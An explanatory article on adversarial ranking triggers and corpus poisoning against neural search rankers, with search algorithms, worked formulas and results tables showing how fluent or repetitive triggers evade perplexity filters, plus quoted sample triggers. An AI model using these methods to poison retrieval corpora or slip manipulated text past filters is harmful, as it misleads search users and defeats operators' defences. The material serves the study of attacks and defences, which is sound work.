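# Fluent adversarial triggers in search ranking and whether perplexity filters detect them

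## What a ranking trigger is and how a perplexity filter scores it

An adversarial ranking trigger is a short text that someone inserts into a document or passage, called the host passage, so that a neural search ranker places it higher than its content deserves. The practice grew out of term spamming, in which site owners packed pages with popular query words and search companies caught them by counting those words. Neural rankers compute relevance from learned associations between texts, so an attacker can use an automated search to find strings of words that raise the relevance score even though no reader would connect them with the query. Most such strings are gibberish, to which a language model gives a very low probability. A search operator can measure that probability and discard the text. Attackers have responded by building triggers from fluent text, which may be less effective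 at raising a document's rank.

### The rankers and the attacker's access to them

Search systems usually use two models, as the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. A fast first-stage model picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents, and a slower second-stage model ranks them.

The first stage is often a dense retriever. It turns every document into a vector in advance, turns the query into a vector when it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Because it computes the document's vector before the query arrives, a trigger has to move that vector towards a region where the attacker expects queries to fall. The second stage is often a cross-encoder, which takes the query and one document as a single input and outputs one relevance score, so the trigger's words interact directly with the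 query's. A more recent option is the LLM ranker, a large language model prompted to put a list of candidates in order. It need not score each document, so a trigger succeeds if the model lists the host passage nearer the top.

The attacker controls only some text in the collection, not the queries, the competing documents, or the ranker. Sometimes that text is a dozen words inside an existing page. In corpus poisoning, which *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) describes, the attacker adds whole new passages to a dense retriever's collection, so there is no genuine host passage to preserve.

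How well an attacker can choose the text depends on access. In a white-box attack the attacker has the ranker's weights and can compute exactly how its score responds to a change of wording. In a black-box attack the attacker sees at most the ranker's outputs. The usual way round this is to send the ranker many queries, collect the ranked lists it returns, and train an imitation model on them, which then supplies the gradients. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, trained two such imitations of a cross-encoder on MS MARCO, a large public collection of queries and web passages. The cross-encoder scored 39.5 on a standard measure of how near the top it places the first relevant passage. An imitation trained on its answers to 6,837 queries scored 37.0, and one trained on 200 queries scored 23.0. (These figures compare ranking quality, so they show only indirectly how closely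 the rankings agree.)

Triggers work less well when the attacker's imitation of the target ranker is poor. When Bigdeli and colleagues built gradient-searched triggers on the better imitation, 81.3% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten, compared with 43.4% when they built the triggers on a ranker trained on unrelated data. For dense retrievers, an attack built against one model can fail completely on another. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, generated passages against each of seven retrievers and tried them on the others, and most of the success rates were 0.0%. A white-box result is therefore closer to an upper bound on what an outsider could do than to a forecast of it.

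### How a gradient search builds a trigger

The standard search method is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name to fool text classifiers with single-character changes. In a news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched one classifier's label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. A BERT-based ranker has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and word fragments), so choosing one swap in a five-token trigger by testing every replacement would take more than 150,000 runs of the ranker. HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement from one forward and one backward pass.

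*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) turned the method into a search for whole triggers. To increase a ranker's relevance score *s*, the search runs as follows.

1. Choose a length and fill every position with a neutral word. Wallace and colleagues repeated "the".
2. Insert this text into the host passage, run the ranker, and compute the gradient of *s* with respect to the embedding of each trigger token, that is, the vector by which the ranker represents the token.
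3. For each position *i* and each vocabulary token *v*, estimate the change in score from putting *v* there:

   Δs ≈ (e_v − e_i) · ∇s

   where e_v is the candidate's embedding, e_i that of the current token, and ∇s the gradient at position *i*.
4. Take the candidates with the highest estimates, run the ranker with each of them in place, and keep the best. A beam search keeps several partial triggers alive at once instead of one.
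5. Repeat until no swap raises the score.

In an example with two-dimensional embeddings, the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token is at (0.1, 0.3). A candidate at (0.6, 0.2) differs from the current token by (0.5, −0.1), so the estimated gain is 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. A candidate at (0.2, 0.9) differs by (0.1, 0.6), so the estimate is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The search would then test the first candidate. The test is necessary because the estimate treats the ranker as linear around the current text, and swapping a whole word is often too large a step for that to hold.

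The triggers found this way are short and effective. When Wallace and colleagues put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) ran the search against a BERT cross-encoder, optimizing only the relevance score. On a test set of short passages, adding three well-chosen tokens to the start of a passage lifted it, on average, from below rank 50 to the top three. About half of the promoting tokens were words from the query. Others were unrelated to the query. For example, "tornadoes" and "hurricane" raised scores for many different queries.

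To attack dense retrievers, Li and colleagues started with a random genuine passage of 50 tokens, picked a position at random, tested the 100 most promising replacements for the token there, and repeated this up to 5,000 times. After they added ten such passages to a collection of 2.7 million, at least one ranked in the top 20 for 97.2% of unseen test queries with Contriever, but for 1.3% with a version of DPR.

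One of the passages begins "decor anniversary correctbilisaria 1945 bombed chile parana". The search started from real prose but did not preserve it, because the formula in step 3 uses the candidate's embedding and the gradient of relevance, with no term for whether the candidate can follow the word before it. The test in step 4 uses the same relevance score. A readable trigger could emerge only by luck, which is unlikely because very few of the roughly 10²² sequences of five tokens are English phrases. Choosing candidates for each position separately makes readable text even less likely, a drawback pointed out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project based on the method of Wallace and colleagues. Wang and colleagues accepted unnatural text as a tradeoff and limited only the number of tokens.

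Early evidence suggested that attacks would rarely succeed if they had to avoid such text. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words in a sentiment classifier, requiring each replacement to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, and leaving function words unchanged. This produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. But that test allowed only one or two substitutions in a short review, and an attacker who can add a free-standing phrase has far more options. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) generates natural-looking triggers from the outset, because anyone checking for meaning would notice gibberish.

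### Perplexity and the filter built on it

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. This is the same as one over the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that hesitated evenly between ten options at every step would give a perplexity of 10.

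If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69. These average 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.8. If the last token is replaced with one of probability 0.0005, its negative logarithm is 7.60, the average rises to 2.77, and the perplexity increases more than fivefold, to 15.9. The same replacement would barely change the perplexity of a hundred-token passage, which is why some filters score a passage in windows.

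Gradient-searched triggers still clearly raise a passage's perplexity. Bigdeli and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compute perplexity for passages that had ranked between 51 and 100. The original passages averaged 37.3. Adding triggers of at most 12 tokens, made with Wang and colleagues' method, raised the average to 107.9.

A perplexity filter computes each document's perplexity and discards the document if the value exceeds a threshold τ. Liu and colleagues trace the use of such filters against ranking attacks to 2020 work on semantic collisions, which are texts that a model scores as relevant to a query even though they are unrelated to it. A threshold is meaningful only for a particular language model, because a stronger model predicts ordinary text better and gives lower values overall.

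At a given threshold τ, the filter's detection rate is the share of manipulated documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine documents it flags. Lowering τ raises both. Because neither rate means much alone, researchers often fix one and report the other. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) set the threshold so that the filter caught 80% of manipulated texts, then counted the genuine texts it flagged. When the manipulated texts came from BEAST, an earlier method that builds text from tokens a language model rates as likely, the filter wrongly flagged 13.3% of genuine texts on MS MARCO. In a collection of a million pages, a hundred of them manipulated, a filter with those rates would catch 80 manipulated pages and discard about 133,000 genuine ones, which would make it unusable for a search engine.

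AUROC sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated text a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Two groups of texts can have very different mean perplexities and still be hard to separate. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested a perplexity detector, with Llama-2-7B as the language model, on documents planted to spoil the answers of a question-answering system. On a set of Wikipedia passages, the genuine texts had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and the planted ones 12.2, the reverse of the difference a perplexity filter relies on, and the AUROC was 0.548. The standard deviation of the genuine texts was 101.1, so a small number of very odd passages must have pulled their mean far above the typical value, while the planted texts sat in a narrow band in the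 middle of the ordinary range. A threshold low enough to catch the planted texts would also flag many genuine ones. AUROC can mislead too, because it gives equal weight to thresholds no operator would use, and a respectable value can hide a low detection rate at the false-positive rates that matter in practice.

### The attacker's problem with a filter in place

Write *q* for the query, *d* for the host passage, *t* for the trigger and d ⊕ t for the passage with the trigger inserted. Without a filter the attacker looks for the *t* that makes s(q, d ⊕ t) as large as possible. With one, the problem becomes:

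maximise s(q, d ⊕ t) over t, subject to PPL(d ⊕ t) ≤ τ and length(t) ≤ L

A constraint removes options, so the best trigger that satisfies it can score at most as high as the best trigger overall. Whether an attacker can match that score under the constraint depends on whether strong triggers exist among predictable texts and whether the attacker's search method can find them. If one search method finds only weak triggers, stronger ones may still exist. The attacker also rarely knows τ or the operator's language model and has to use a substitute for each.

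Liu and colleagues give a more general version, in which the attacker maximises the rank gained plus a weighted term for the similarity between the altered document and the original. The similarity term limits how much the meaning changes, which is separate from how predictable the text is. An altered passage can keep its meaning and still contain a burst of improbable tokens, or it can be predictable but promote a different product from the original.

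### Four things that "natural" can mean

The literature tends to group such restrictions under the word "naturalness". Liu and colleagues list four measures of it for a manipulated document: a spamicity score based on term frequencies, the number of errors a grammar checker finds, GPT-2 perplexity, and the opinion of human readers. These measure different properties, and a trigger can have one property without another.

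A text can have low perplexity under a particular language model and still make no sense to a person. In the BEAST texts, each token was likely given the ones before it, but the texts were still recognisable as nonsense. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate texts for readability from 0 to 5, and a threshold on the ratings caught 80% of the BEAST texts without flagging any of the genuine MS MARCO passages in the test.

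Grammaticality concerns sentence structure. "The marmalade audits eleven patient staircases" is grammatical but very improbable, so it would pass a grammar check and fail a perplexity filter. Researchers measure grammaticality with grammar checkers or linguistic acceptability, a classifier's estimate of how grammatical a text is. Readability formulas are no substitute. Bigdeli and colleagues also computed the Dale–Chall score, a school-grade level based on sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. The triggers that nearly tripled perplexity raised this score only from 9.8 to 10.7.

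Coherence with the host passage is how well the trigger fits the text around it. A sentence about mortgage rates can be fluent but out of place in an article on kidney stones. Bigdeli and colleagues estimate coherence with a model that predicts whether one piece of text is likely to follow another.

The last property is the absence of visible intent to manipulate. The sentence "This page is the most complete guide to treating kidney stones" would be predictable, grammatical and on topic in that article, but a reader might still see it as an attempt to influence the ranking. Copying the query to the front of the passage shows the intent more openly, yet it raised average perplexity only from 37.3 to 45.4 in the tests by Bigdeli and colleagues.

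Which of these an attacker needs depends on their aim. Someone who wants a customer to read and trust the host passage needs all four. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants to fill the top results with useless text. It argues that hiding the manipulation from users is then neither necessary nor practical, because the attack succeeds when a user opens the top result and finds nonsense. Even that attacker has to get past an automatic filter first, so the paper presents the low perplexity of its documents as an advantage.

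## Adding a language model to the trigger search

HotFlip chooses each word only by its effect on the relevance score. To pass a perplexity filter, an attacker needs a search that also accounts for how predictable the text is. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, added a language model to the search for this purpose. They then measured how much genuine text an operator would lose by filtering out the text this search produced.

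A semantic collision is text that is unrelated to a query but that the model scores as a match for it. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the text alters the model's output but not the text's meaning. A collision that an attacker inserts into a document to raise its rank is called a trigger.

Song and colleagues attacked models for four tasks: recognising paraphrases, ranking documents, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing the sentences that summarise an article. Each model gives a score S(x, c) to an input x and a candidate text c, so the same search method works on all of them. The attacker has white-box access to each model.

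To keep the collisions unrelated to the query, the researchers barred the search from using the query's own content words and the 500 to 2,000 other words that scored highest against the query. This made the task harder than a real attack would be, since query words often make effective triggers, as Wang and colleagues found. But the search still found related words, such as "wireless", "cables" and "postal courier" for the query "abuses of e-mail", and one collision for "How can I slowly lose weight?" begins "fat Ensure burner". So some of the texts are more closely related to their queries than the definition implies, and part of their score may reflect a real association.

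### The aggressive search

The simplest version, which Song and colleagues call aggressive, looks for the highest score and ignores fluency. It works with soft words, which are weighted mixtures of the whole vocabulary, and chooses whole words later, whereas HotFlip swaps whole words from the start.

Each position t in the text has a vector z_t with one number for every vocabulary word. The soft word at that position is

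c̃_t = softmax(z_t / T)

where softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and T is a temperature that controls how far the weight concentrates on a few words. The ranker receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. A soft word with weight 0.7 on "storm" and 0.3 on "flood" is a point between the two, and it corresponds to no word in the language. The advantage is that the score now changes smoothly as the weights change, so the attacker can improve it in small steps. The search runs as follows.

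1. Set every z_t to zero, which gives all words equal weight at all positions.
2. Run the ranker on the soft text, compute the gradient of S with respect to every z_t, and move all of them in the direction that raises S. This is gradient ascent, and each round has 30 such steps.
3. Replace the soft words with real ones from left to right. At each position, take the K words with the highest values in z_t (50 in the retrieval test). Put each one after the real words already chosen and before the soft words still to come, and score the whole text. A beam search keeps the best five partial texts.
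4. Turn the best complete text back into soft words, with weight 0.9 on each chosen word and the remaining 0.1 spread over the vocabulary. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops rising.

Taking the heaviest word at each position would be quicker, but Song and colleagues found that this gave worse results because it ignores how neighbouring words affect one another. In step 3, the soft words to the right stand in for the rest of the text, so the choice of each word depends partly on what is likely to follow.

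The output is gibberish, though it can contain a message. For the question "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" one collision reads "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", which the target model classified as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. The attacks took 10 to 60 seconds per text on a single RTX 2080, a graphics card of the time.

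### The joint objective

To bring the perplexity down, Song and colleagues changed what the search maximises:

maximise (1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that a language model gives to the whole text, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker sets. For a text of N tokens, log P(c) equals −N · log PPL(c), so at a fixed length a higher log P means a lower perplexity. The formula penalizes improbable words but sets no threshold, so the attacker finds out only afterwards whether the text is predictable enough to pass a given filter.

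Suppose the search must choose between two words. Word A would bring S to 0.9 but has a log-probability of −9 (a probability of about 1 in 8,000). Word B would bring S to only 0.6 but has a log-probability of −3 (about 1 in 20).

| β | Word A | Word B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.702 | 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.528 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.09 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 | B |

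The choice switches where A's weighted advantage in relevance equals B's weighted advantage in probability: (1 − β) × 0.3 = β × 6. This gives β = 0.3 / 6.3, or about 0.048.

Such small values of β matter because the two terms are on different scales. A text of 35 tokens with an average log-probability of −4 has a log P of −140. At β = 0.015, the value for fluent collisions in the retrieval test, the language model term subtracts 2.1 from the total, while the mean relevance scores in that test all lay between −1 and 1.7. A value of β that suits one ranker may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

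The attacker can't try every possible text, so they need a practical way to maximise the sum. Song and colleagues tried two methods, which they call regularised aggressive and natural.

### A fluency penalty and a tail of common words

The regularised search keeps the soft words and adds a penalty for mixtures that a language model finds unlikely. At each position the language model predicts a probability for every possible next word. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the soft word's weights and those predictions:

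H = −Σ_w c̃_t(w) · log P(w | c̃_1, …, c̃_{t−1})

If the language model gives "storm" a probability of 0.5 and "flood" 0.01, a mixture with weight 0.7 on "storm" and 0.3 on "flood" has a penalty of 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 1.87. Moving all the weight to "storm" lowers the penalty to 0.69. Gradient ascent on the relevance score minus this penalty therefore shifts weight towards predictable words, unless that lowers the relevance score too much.

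This penalty constrains the final text only loosely. The language model receives mixtures of words instead of real words, so its predictions are approximate. In the code that accompanies *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, at least in the scripts for paraphrases and dialogue, the penalty also affects only which words make the shortlist. When the beam search replaces soft words with real ones, it ranks the shortlisted candidates by the target model's score alone.

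Song and colleagues reduced perplexity further with a much cruder method. They let the search choose freely for part of the text and restricted the rest to very common words. In the scripts for paraphrases and dialogue, the only words allowed there are "the", "of", "and", "a" and "to". They fill the second half of a paraphrase collision and the last two thirds of a dialogue collision. In the retrieval test, the regularised texts were 60 tokens long and the aggressive ones 30. The example for "abuses of e-mail" ends with a long run of these common words, beginning "the a and a to and a and a to".

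The device relies on degeneration, a known weakness of language models in which they tend to repeat themselves and rate repetition as very probable. Holtzman and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text recognition, summarises their finding that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with every occurrence.

Repetition lowers the perplexity of the whole text because perplexity is an average. When a text has two halves of equal length, its perplexity is the geometric mean of theirs. If a language model gave each of the five common words a probability of one fifth throughout the tail, the tail's perplexity would be 5. Thirty words of gibberish with a perplexity of 3,000, followed by a tail of the same length, would have a perplexity of √(3,000 × 5), or about 122, though the gibberish would be no more readable.

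Later work suggests that newer language models still have this weakness. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of repeating it in over 90% of cases. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) describes degeneration as partly solved in large language models, but this refers to the text the models write, whereas a filter uses the probability they give to text written by someone else. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on language models made smaller by pruning, tested this second case by feeding a model the same sentence repeatedly. The probability of the repeated words soon levelled off close to 1. However, these experiments repeated whole sentences with the words in a fixed order. A jumble of five common words is less regular, so the experiments support the trick only indirectly.

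### Decoding with a language model

The natural search works the other way round. A language model writes the text one word at a time, as it would when generating ordinary prose, and the attacker steers each choice towards the query. For each new position t:

1. The language model reads the words chosen so far and outputs its logits ℓ_t. These are raw scores, one per vocabulary word, which softmax would turn into next-word probabilities.
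2. The search adds a vector δ to the logits, starting from zero, and adjusts it with five gradient steps. Each step raises the target model's score for the text so far followed by the soft word softmax((ℓ_t + δ) / T).
3. It takes the K words with the highest values in ℓ_t + δ (150 in the retrieval test).
4. It scores each of these real words with (1 − β) · S + β · log P, using the language model's original probabilities.
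5. A beam search keeps the ten best partial texts and moves to the next position.

Steps 1 to 3 save time. The language model produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary in one run, but the ranker must run once for every candidate word. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, ten partial texts and 35 positions, a full comparison would take about 10.7 million runs of the ranker for a single collision. A shortlist of 150 reduces that to about 52,500. Without steering, the shortlist would contain the words that usually come next, few of which would help with the query. Adjusting the logits brings useful words onto the list while still excluding those that the language model rates as very unlikely. Song and colleagues adapted this idea from Plug and Play LM, a 2020 method for steering the topic or tone of generated text. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reused the decoding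 for an attack called PAT.

The search thus promotes fluency through both the shortlist and β. In the test on paraphrases of Quora questions, the researchers set β to 0, so only the shortlist kept the text fluent. The natural collision for the question about losing weight was "be able that in less long time it", which is barely English. On a set of news sentences, with β at 0.05, one collision read "in 1989 and joined the new york giants in 1990". The target model gave this fragment an 81.7% probability of being a paraphrase of a sentence about executives at the company PCCW. The words follow each other plausibly, but the text starts mid-sentence and is unrelated to the input.

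The search also needs a language model with the same vocabulary as the target model. For targets built on BERT, Song and colleagues trained a second BERT on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. The filter in their tests used GPT-2, so collisions for those targets had to pass a filter based on a different language model from the one that guided the search, as they would in practice.

### The retrieval test

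For document retrieval, the target was a ranker that Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented in *Applying BERT to Document Retrieval with Birch*. Birch takes 1,000 candidate articles from a keyword search and reorders them. It uses BERT as a cross-encoder to score individual sentences against the query, and then combines the results:

score = γ · S_BM25 + (1 − γ) · Σ κ_i · S(query, sentence i)

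S_BM25 is the keyword score, and the sum runs over the article's highest-scoring sentences. The attack code gives them weights κ of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and sets γ to 0.6. This design helps the attacker because one inserted sentence with a very high score takes the largest weight, however irrelevant the rest of the article is. The collisions contained no query words, so they gained nothing from the keyword score, and any rise in rank came from BERT.

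Song and colleagues used newspaper articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, along with 50 search topics. For each topic, they picked irrelevant articles that Birch had ranked between 900 and 1,000 and inserted a collision into each. To test the filter, they set the GPT-2 perplexity threshold to catch a fixed share of each kind of collision, then counted how many genuine texts it also discarded.

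| Search | Articles reaching top 10 | Articles reaching top 100 | Genuine text lost when the filter catches 90% | Genuine text lost when the filter catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Aggressive | 49.9% | 86.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Regularised | 20.6% | 69.7% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
| Natural | 12.3% | 60.6% | 13.7% | 10.9% |

These results are from 2020 and are limited to models of the BERT generation, with GPT-2 as the filter. Requiring fluency reduced success most near the top of the ranking, with natural collisions reaching the top ten only a quarter as often as aggressive ones, but the top 100 about 70% as often. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent collisions may be harder to find for search topics because these are short phrases with narrow meanings. Both constrained searches still did far better than HotFlip, which had no fluency constraint, so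 much of the apparent effect of a constraint can depend on the quality of the search.

An operator could have used the filter to remove the aggressive texts while losing almost no genuine ones. But to catch 90% of the natural collisions, the operator would have had to discard about one genuine text in seven.

The regularised collisions, which end in "the a and a to", did better than the natural ones on every measure in the table, raising more articles and proving harder to filter out. The threshold that caught 90% of the natural collisions also wrongly flagged 13.7% of genuine text. It would have caught fewer than 80% of the regularised collisions, because catching 80% of those meant flagging 17.8% of genuine text. An attacker who had to get past only Birch and this filter would have done better with text that no person could read. Predictable text has low perplexity, and repeating common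 words is an easier way to make text predictable than writing sentences.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of readability, because the regularised texts were almost twice as long as the natural ones (60 tokens versus 35). Their freely chosen half was nearly as long as a whole natural collision, and the search could use that half to raise the score while the tail brought down the average. The natural search may also have been unable to use the same shortcut, because in the scripts for paraphrases and dialogue it penalises words it has already used, which makes a tail of five repeated words very unlikely.

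Grammar checking picks up problems that don't show in the average. Liu, Kang and colleagues later ran passages containing each kind of collision through Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, which counted 137 issues for the regularised texts, 114 for the aggressive ones and 88 for the natural ones, compared with 77 for the original passages. The regularised collisions had the most issues, although they were the hardest for the perplexity filter to catch on retrieval.

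### How much evasion depends on the task

The retrieval result did not hold on the other tasks. The table below compares the two constrained searches on all five of Song and colleagues' datasets. Depending on the task, success means that the model accepted the collision as a paraphrase, the article reached the top ten, or the collision ranked first among the candidate replies or summary sentences. The dialogue success rates are for a model that encodes the conversation and the reply separately.

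| Dataset | Success: regularised | Success: natural | Genuine text lost at 90% caught: regularised | Genuine text lost at 90% caught: natural | β for natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, news | 81.0% | 98.6% | 47.5% | 94.9% | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases, Quora | 91.1% | 88.8% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 0 |
| Retrieval | 20.6% | 12.3% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 0.015 |
| Dialogue | 92.9% | 86.0% | 76.5% | 93.8% | 0.15 |
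| Summaries | 90.7% | 30.4% | 52.8% | 59.8% | 0.02 |

Retrieval is the only one of the five where natural collisions were easier to filter out than regularised ones. On the news paraphrases, natural collisions both succeeded and evaded filtering more often than regularised ones.

On dialogue, a perplexity filter set to catch 90% of the natural collisions also removed 93.8% of the real text. Discarding 90% of all texts at random would catch the same share of collisions and lose slightly less real text. Most of the collisions must therefore have had lower perplexity than most of the real dialogue.

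The genuine text probably explains part of the difference. The dialogue lines are short, informal and in lower case, so they may be hard for GPT-2 to predict, while edited newspaper prose is more regular, which makes odd text stand out. But the researchers also chose a separate β for each dataset. The filter removed over 90% of the genuine text on the two datasets with the highest β, and removed the least on the two with the lowest. The scores S are on different scales, so the values of β are not strictly comparable, and five datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. A higher β on retrieval might have produced collisions that were harder to filter but weaker. Song and colleagues report only one setting per search and dataset, so the results don't show how strength and fluency trade off across settings.

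The scripts for paraphrases and dialogue, at least, also computed perplexity for the collision alone. Even an aggressive collision would be harder to detect within a whole article. But a filter that scored the text in short windows would expose the gibberish at the start of a regularised collision, because the tail could no longer dilute it.

Song and colleagues considered a classifier trained to recognise machine-generated text as another defence, but did not test one. They expected it to work only while the attacker was unaware of it, because an attacker who knew the classifier could use it when crafting the collisions, much as their own attack had used the language model.

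### Collisions on other rankers

All of these figures are for an attacker who has the target model's weights. Song and colleagues also built collisions against one BERT paraphrase model and tried them on another trained with a different random seed. On the second model, 64.5% of the aggressive collisions, 38.9% of the regularised ones and 41.4% of the natural ones still worked. None worked on a model built on RoBERTa, a separately pre-trained relative of BERT.

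Liu, Kang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2022 on rankers that score short passages, and the collisions were much weaker. They adapted the code to a BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO and inserted the collisions into the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each query. Even on the ranker used to build the collisions, only 13.4% of passages with aggressive collisions reached the top 100, compared with 10.8% for regularised and 9.1% for natural ones. They suspect that Birch was an easier target because it picks out key sentences, whereas a passage ranker encodes the passage as a whole. Length may also have mattered. They describe their triggers as six words long, compared with 30 to 60 tokens in the 2020 retrieval test, which would leave the attack far fewer words to choose.

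Natural collisions were the least effective type on the original ranker, but the most effective when the same collisions were tested on rankers the attacker had no access to. On a larger BERT ranker, 8.2% of passages with natural collisions reached the top 100, compared with 1.8% for aggressive and 0.4% for regularised ones. On MiniLM, a compact cross-encoder, the figures were 3.8%, 0.0% and 0.8%. One possible reason is that gibberish exploits peculiarities of a single set of weights, while words to which a language model assigns high probability draw on associations that many rankers learn. The percentages are small, but they suggest that tests with full access to a ranker may overstate how much fluency weakens an outsider's attack.

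## Making the trigger fit the passage around it

Song and colleagues' search used a language model to score only the collision's own words, without the host passage, so a collision could be predictable and still be unrelated to the text around it. For a sentence about company executives, their search produced the phrase about joining the New York Giants, which would puzzle readers of a business article.

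A perplexity filter can easily miss such a phrase. An off-topic sentence is less predictable than it would be among related text, but the filter averages over the whole passage. If a 200-token passage has a perplexity of 30, and an attacker inserts a 12-token sentence whose tokens have a perplexity of 90 in that position, the perplexity of the whole passage rises only to 31.9. A reader would notice the change of topic at once, however, and software that compares neighbouring sentences might detect it too.

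To make the trigger fit the passage around it, attackers add coherence with that passage to the objective they optimize. Coherence often conflicts with relevance to the query. If a passage ranks low because it is about something else, the query-related words that would raise its rank rarely fit the passage.

### A coherence term in the token search

Liu, Kang and colleagues added a coherence term to PAT, their 2022 attack on black-box rankers. The attacker trains a model to imitate the target ranker, using pairs of passages from the target's ranked lists and teaching the model to give the higher-ranked passage in each pair the higher score. After training on about 2.7 million pairs, the imitation of MiniLM shared 77% of its top ten results with the original.

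The imitation model learned from comparisons, and PAT uses a comparison to guide the search as well. It sets the host passage against an anchor, which is the text of the three passages that rank highest for the query. In simplified form, the search lowers the loss

L = −log σ( s(q, t ⊕ d) − s(q, a) )

where s is the imitation model's score, q the query, t the trigger, d the host passage and a the anchor. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the host passage outranks the anchor. If the host passage scores 3 points below the anchor, the loss is 3.05. At 1 point below it is 1.31, and at 2 points above it is 0.13. The search therefore gains a lot by catching up with the best passages and very little by going beyond them.

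The search also gives a fixed bonus to words in the anchor and to the 200 words that the imitation model associates most closely with the query, so these words are more likely to reach the shortlist.

The search then builds the trigger word by word with a language model, as the natural search for collisions does, except that the gradient steps lower this loss. PAT also scores each candidate word w differently:

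s(q, t_w) + λ₁ · log P(t_w) + λ₂ · f(d, t_w)

Here t_w is the trigger so far with w added, log P is its log-probability under the language model, and f is the probability that t_w continues the host passage. Liu, Kang and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.1 and λ₂ to 0.8.

The function f comes from next-sentence prediction, one of BERT's original training tasks. In this task, BERT was trained to distinguish consecutive text segments from random pairs. Random pairs usually differ in topic, so a trigger can probably score highly just by sharing the passage's subject, even if it would make an odd next sentence.

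Because f is a probability, the coherence term can add at most 0.8 to the total. Suppose two words give triggers with the same log-probability of −20. The first has a relevance score of 2.0 and a coherence of 0.2, for a total of 2.0 − 2.0 + 0.16 = 0.16. The second has a relevance score of 1.6 and a coherence of 0.9, for a total of 1.6 − 2.0 + 0.72 = 0.32. The search picks the second word, even though its relevance score is 0.4 lower. If the relevance gap were larger than 0.8, the search would pick the first word regardless of coherence.

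Oddly, the formula measures whether the trigger could follow the host passage, even though Liu, Kang and colleagues put the trigger before the passage in their main tests.

### What each constraint cost PAT

Liu, Kang and colleagues measured the effect of the two constraints by removing them in turn. As in their test of collisions, they put six-word triggers at the start of the five lowest-ranked passages for each of 100 queries. The table shows results for MiniLM and the larger BERT ranker. For each, the attacker built the triggers using an imitation of that ranker.

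| Trigger | MiniLM: top 20 | MiniLM: top 100 | Larger BERT: top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT with both constraints | 4.6% | 15.2% | 21.6% |
| Without the fluency term | 4.8% | 20.4% | 31.2% |
| Without the coherence term | 11.0% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| Without either | 17.2% | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Query stuffing | 68.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% |

(The running text of *Order-Disorder* gives 20.4% for the full method on MiniLM, but both of the tables that cover this test give 15.2%.)

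On MiniLM, the coherence term reduced the trigger's success more than the fluency term did. Adding only the fluency term to an unconstrained search lowered the share of passages reaching the top 100 by 4 percentage points, while adding only the coherence term lowered it by 13. When the search already had the coherence term, adding fluency barely lowered the share reaching the top 20. Coherence is probably harder to satisfy because the lowest-ranked passages are mostly about something other than the query. Many phrases about the query are fluent, but few of them also suit the passage.

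This ordering did not hold for the larger BERT ranker, where either constraint alone caused a drop of 8 or 9 points. Each figure comes from 500 passages and a single pair of weights, so the results can't show how the drop would change if the attacker required slightly less coherence.

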